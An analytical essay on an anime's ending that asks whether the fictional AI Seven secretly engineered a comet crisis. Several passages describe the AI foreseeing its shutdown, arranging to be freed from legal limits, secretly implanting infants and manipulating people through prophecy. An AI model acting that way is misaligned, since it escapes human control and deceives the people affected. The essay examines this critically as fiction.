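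Seven's successor benefited from the crisis. It lost its last limits, and according to the Encyclopedia, its intelligence is about ten times the original's. Governments then repealed the limiter laws for every other AI. A reader commenting at Lost in Anime suspects that this was the real aim. On this theory, Seven foresaw its own shutdown and made sure that Konoha could one day release it from its limits. The theory fits the events about as well as the one about Mina. But benefiting from a disaster is weak evidence of having planned it, since Mina also benefited and nobody accuses her of planning it.

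The Encyclopedia concludes that Seven had "clearly planned all this". Henderson says only that the film strongly implies it, which is closer to the evidence. Seven probably planned something, since Iso would hardly have made the suspicion so prominent if he wanted viewers to dismiss it. It is much less certain that the plan included the fault in the implants.

### Foreseeing a choice and controlling it

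Even perfect foresight would not mean that Seven made the children act as they did. A father who knows that his daughter will pick chocolate ice cream has not made her pick it. The sixth-century philosopher Boethius argued similarly that God can know what people will do without forcing them to do it.

However, the friends suspect that Seven did more than know what would happen. They think it put the devices in the children's heads and set up the emergency in which the children would need them. That would be like the father removing every other flavour from the freezer before his daughter chooses. He would have controlled the result, even if she likes chocolate best.

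By that standard, Seven controlled some of the children's choices more than others. Touya and Konoha never chose to have implants, and with a comet approaching they had little choice about calling Second Seven. As far as anyone can tell, connecting it to the internet was Konoha's own idea. Ogiue Maniax's doubt about how far adults can control children applies equally to an AI that last had contact with the pair when they were toddlers.

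Konoha's survival is the hardest event to explain if Seven planned everything. Second Seven agreed to turn the comet before her heart stopped, so a plan to avert the impact no longer needed her. After the fifth episode, Lost in Anime raised the possibility that Seven had engineered Konoha's death once she had played her part, which would suit a mind that puts humanity before humans. It added that the new Seven, knowing more, might not have made the same choice. If Konoha is right that Seven cannot predict everything, the friends' theory is too sweeping, and Seven could have planned at most the broad course of events.

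### What the results can excuse

If Seven planned the crisis, it deserves little credit for saving billions of people from the comet, because it also arranged for the comet to threaten the Earth. The comet was also too small to have killed billions. Seven's defenders can still point to one degree of cooling, a wave of emigration, the years of life that the implants gave to the moonchildren, and the good health of Touya and Konoha.

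Those years count for a lot, and any objection based on consent should take them into account. Infants can't agree to medical treatment, so doctors routinely ask their parents instead. If Seven had told the parents that its only workable implant might kill their child at puberty, most would surely have accepted it. But the families expected a temporary device. If Seven secretly built one that would stay in place and connect their children to an AI, nobody agreed to that, and the secrecy also left the children no chance to prepare for the danger.

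The charge is more serious because three other children also received implants and later died. If a deliberate fault killed them, they died for a conversation they had no part in. A suspicious viewer could even think five children were given implants to ensure that at least one channel would survive until Seven needed it.

According to the Encyclopedia, the film's answer to whether the greater good can justify terrible deeds is "No", and Henderson praises its heroes for refusing to sacrifice the few for the many. Henderson is writing about John Doe, but the objection applies just as well to Seven if it risked five infants to bring about a better future. The film's morality is therefore more consistent if the fault was an accident.

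### Leaving the cradle of fate

Nasa lives by Seven's predictions. In Iso's first plot she was Touya's age and one of two main characters, and in the finished film she resembles what he might have become. Henderson describes her as an ordinary, caring professional who sincerely believes she is doing right. Lost in Anime replies, in effect, that she is still a terrorist who tried to cause billions of deaths. Both descriptions fit. She doesn't want to hurt anyone on Anshin, and her gun is fake. According to TV Tropes, she acts like a violent maniac so that the children won't fight back.

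Nasa believes that the Poem foretold her sacrifice, so she opens the airlock while Touya begs her not to. Dupree and Thomas compare her to somebody who thinks a bad day happened because her horoscope said it would. In Nasa's case, the prophecy comes true only because she obeys it. This is also the film's clearest example of how Seven could control people with a prediction. Seven would not need to force or even contact Nasa, because she acts on the prophecy herself.

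Her parting plea to Konoha to resist fate is strange, since she is accepting her own, but Konoha takes the advice. Konoha later speaks of escaping the cradle of fate, and Dupree and Thomas explain that a fixed destiny can be comforting because it spares people the risks of an uncertain future. That fits Konoha's calm in the early episodes, when she was sure to die and so had nothing to decide. Henderson adds that stories often have a disabled girl die nobly to save everyone else, and that this film avoids that ending.

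Touya also defies fate, by refusing to accept Konoha's death. His own cradle is space, where he could feel superior to people he had never met, so he moves to Earth while others emigrate from it. Most of the friends settle in Estonia, where UN2's successor, UN3, has its headquarters. Taiyo wants to stay on Earth and look after it as a cradle for others, and Lost in Anime thinks he may have a point, since cradles are useful.

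None of this settles what Seven intended. If its plan covered everything, it also covered Konoha's change of heart. But she has no way to know whether it did, and Nasa's example shows how much harm people can do by treating a forecast as an order. Konoha therefore has good reason to act as though her future is undecided, whatever Seven knew.

### The children as makers of implants

After the rescue, Touya and Konoha develop new implants that let children grow up safely in space. Touya, who is 14, founds a company to make them and names it FiTsZ, after a nonsense word that Seven produced shortly before its shutdown. TV Tropes reports a theory that the word stands for an unpredictable future.

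The two have kept the technology that nearly killed them, and now make it themselves. Their advantages over Seven are that they know what a failed implant does to a child, can explain their decisions to parents, and can answer for their mistakes. Henderson says that the new technology improves on Seven's designs. Mass production should also help, because a company with thousands of patients has a reason to keep repairing its product, whereas the manufacturer of Seven's implants went bankrupt and left behind only two patients.

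Their own dependence ended when the old implants dissolved, but other children will now depend on the new ones. Infants on the Moon still can't survive its gravity unaided, and they can't consent to an operation. There may soon be far more of them than the original fifteen. Their parents can at least choose to stay on Earth, a choice the moonchildren never had.

It matters whether anyone besides Touya understands the new design. He gained much of his knowledge while his mind was joined to Second Seven, and unless he can teach it to other engineers, his patients will depend on one teenager instead of one AI. If he can teach it, others can repair the implants without him, and an archive of designs, like the one Kouvas and colleagues want for real neural implants, would be useful. Outside engineers should also check whether the new implants can receive signals, since a copy of Seven's design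 might include its channel for sending them.

We Got This Covered quotes Iso as saying that children will use AI and other new products "in unexpected ways". He was speaking generally, not about the implants, but the remark fits Touya and Konoha, who take a device that Seven made for them and start making it for others. If Seven foresaw even this, it was not unexpected, so the remark is more consistent with Seven having planned some events than all of them.

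Cryptic messages later lead the friends to the ruins of the Linnahall, a Soviet-era concert hall in Tallinn, where they hear Seven calling from deep space. Their old implants are gone by then, so Seven evidently has other ways to reach them. Touya says, "We should hurry up and go there." He may be leaving another cradle or again doing what Seven wants.

### How critics received the ending

Many critics find the ending hopeful and satisfying. SlashFilm calls it very emotional and compares it to a Rube Goldberg machine, in which one small event sets off the next. Ross Locksley of UK Anime Network, reviewing the film in November 2025, thinks it wraps up the story "in a very satisfying manner". Lost in Anime is more guarded about the hope. In its view, Iso gives viewers a few hours to feel that things might turn out well, without promising that they will.

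Others find the resolution strained. The Encyclopedia says that its drama "does not entirely engage", and even Henderson, who admires the film's politics, concedes that the philosophical talks inside an AI's mind may stretch belief. The commenter at Lost in Anime likes the idea of Touya defying fate but thinks the film spends too little time on his bond with Konoha for the rescue to have its full effect. Bubbleblabber's *English Dub Review* says the ending is really the only bad thing about the series, and that the series feels unfinished and should have had twelve episodes.

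The complaints about haste are fair, since Iso had to cut important scenes near the end. Dupree and Thomas report that one of them found the second half messy at first, but that it made sense after more thought. More thought can clarify the plot, because later scenes explain earlier ones, but it can't supply evidence about Seven's intentions that the film leaves out. Iso has said that he would love to release a director's cut.
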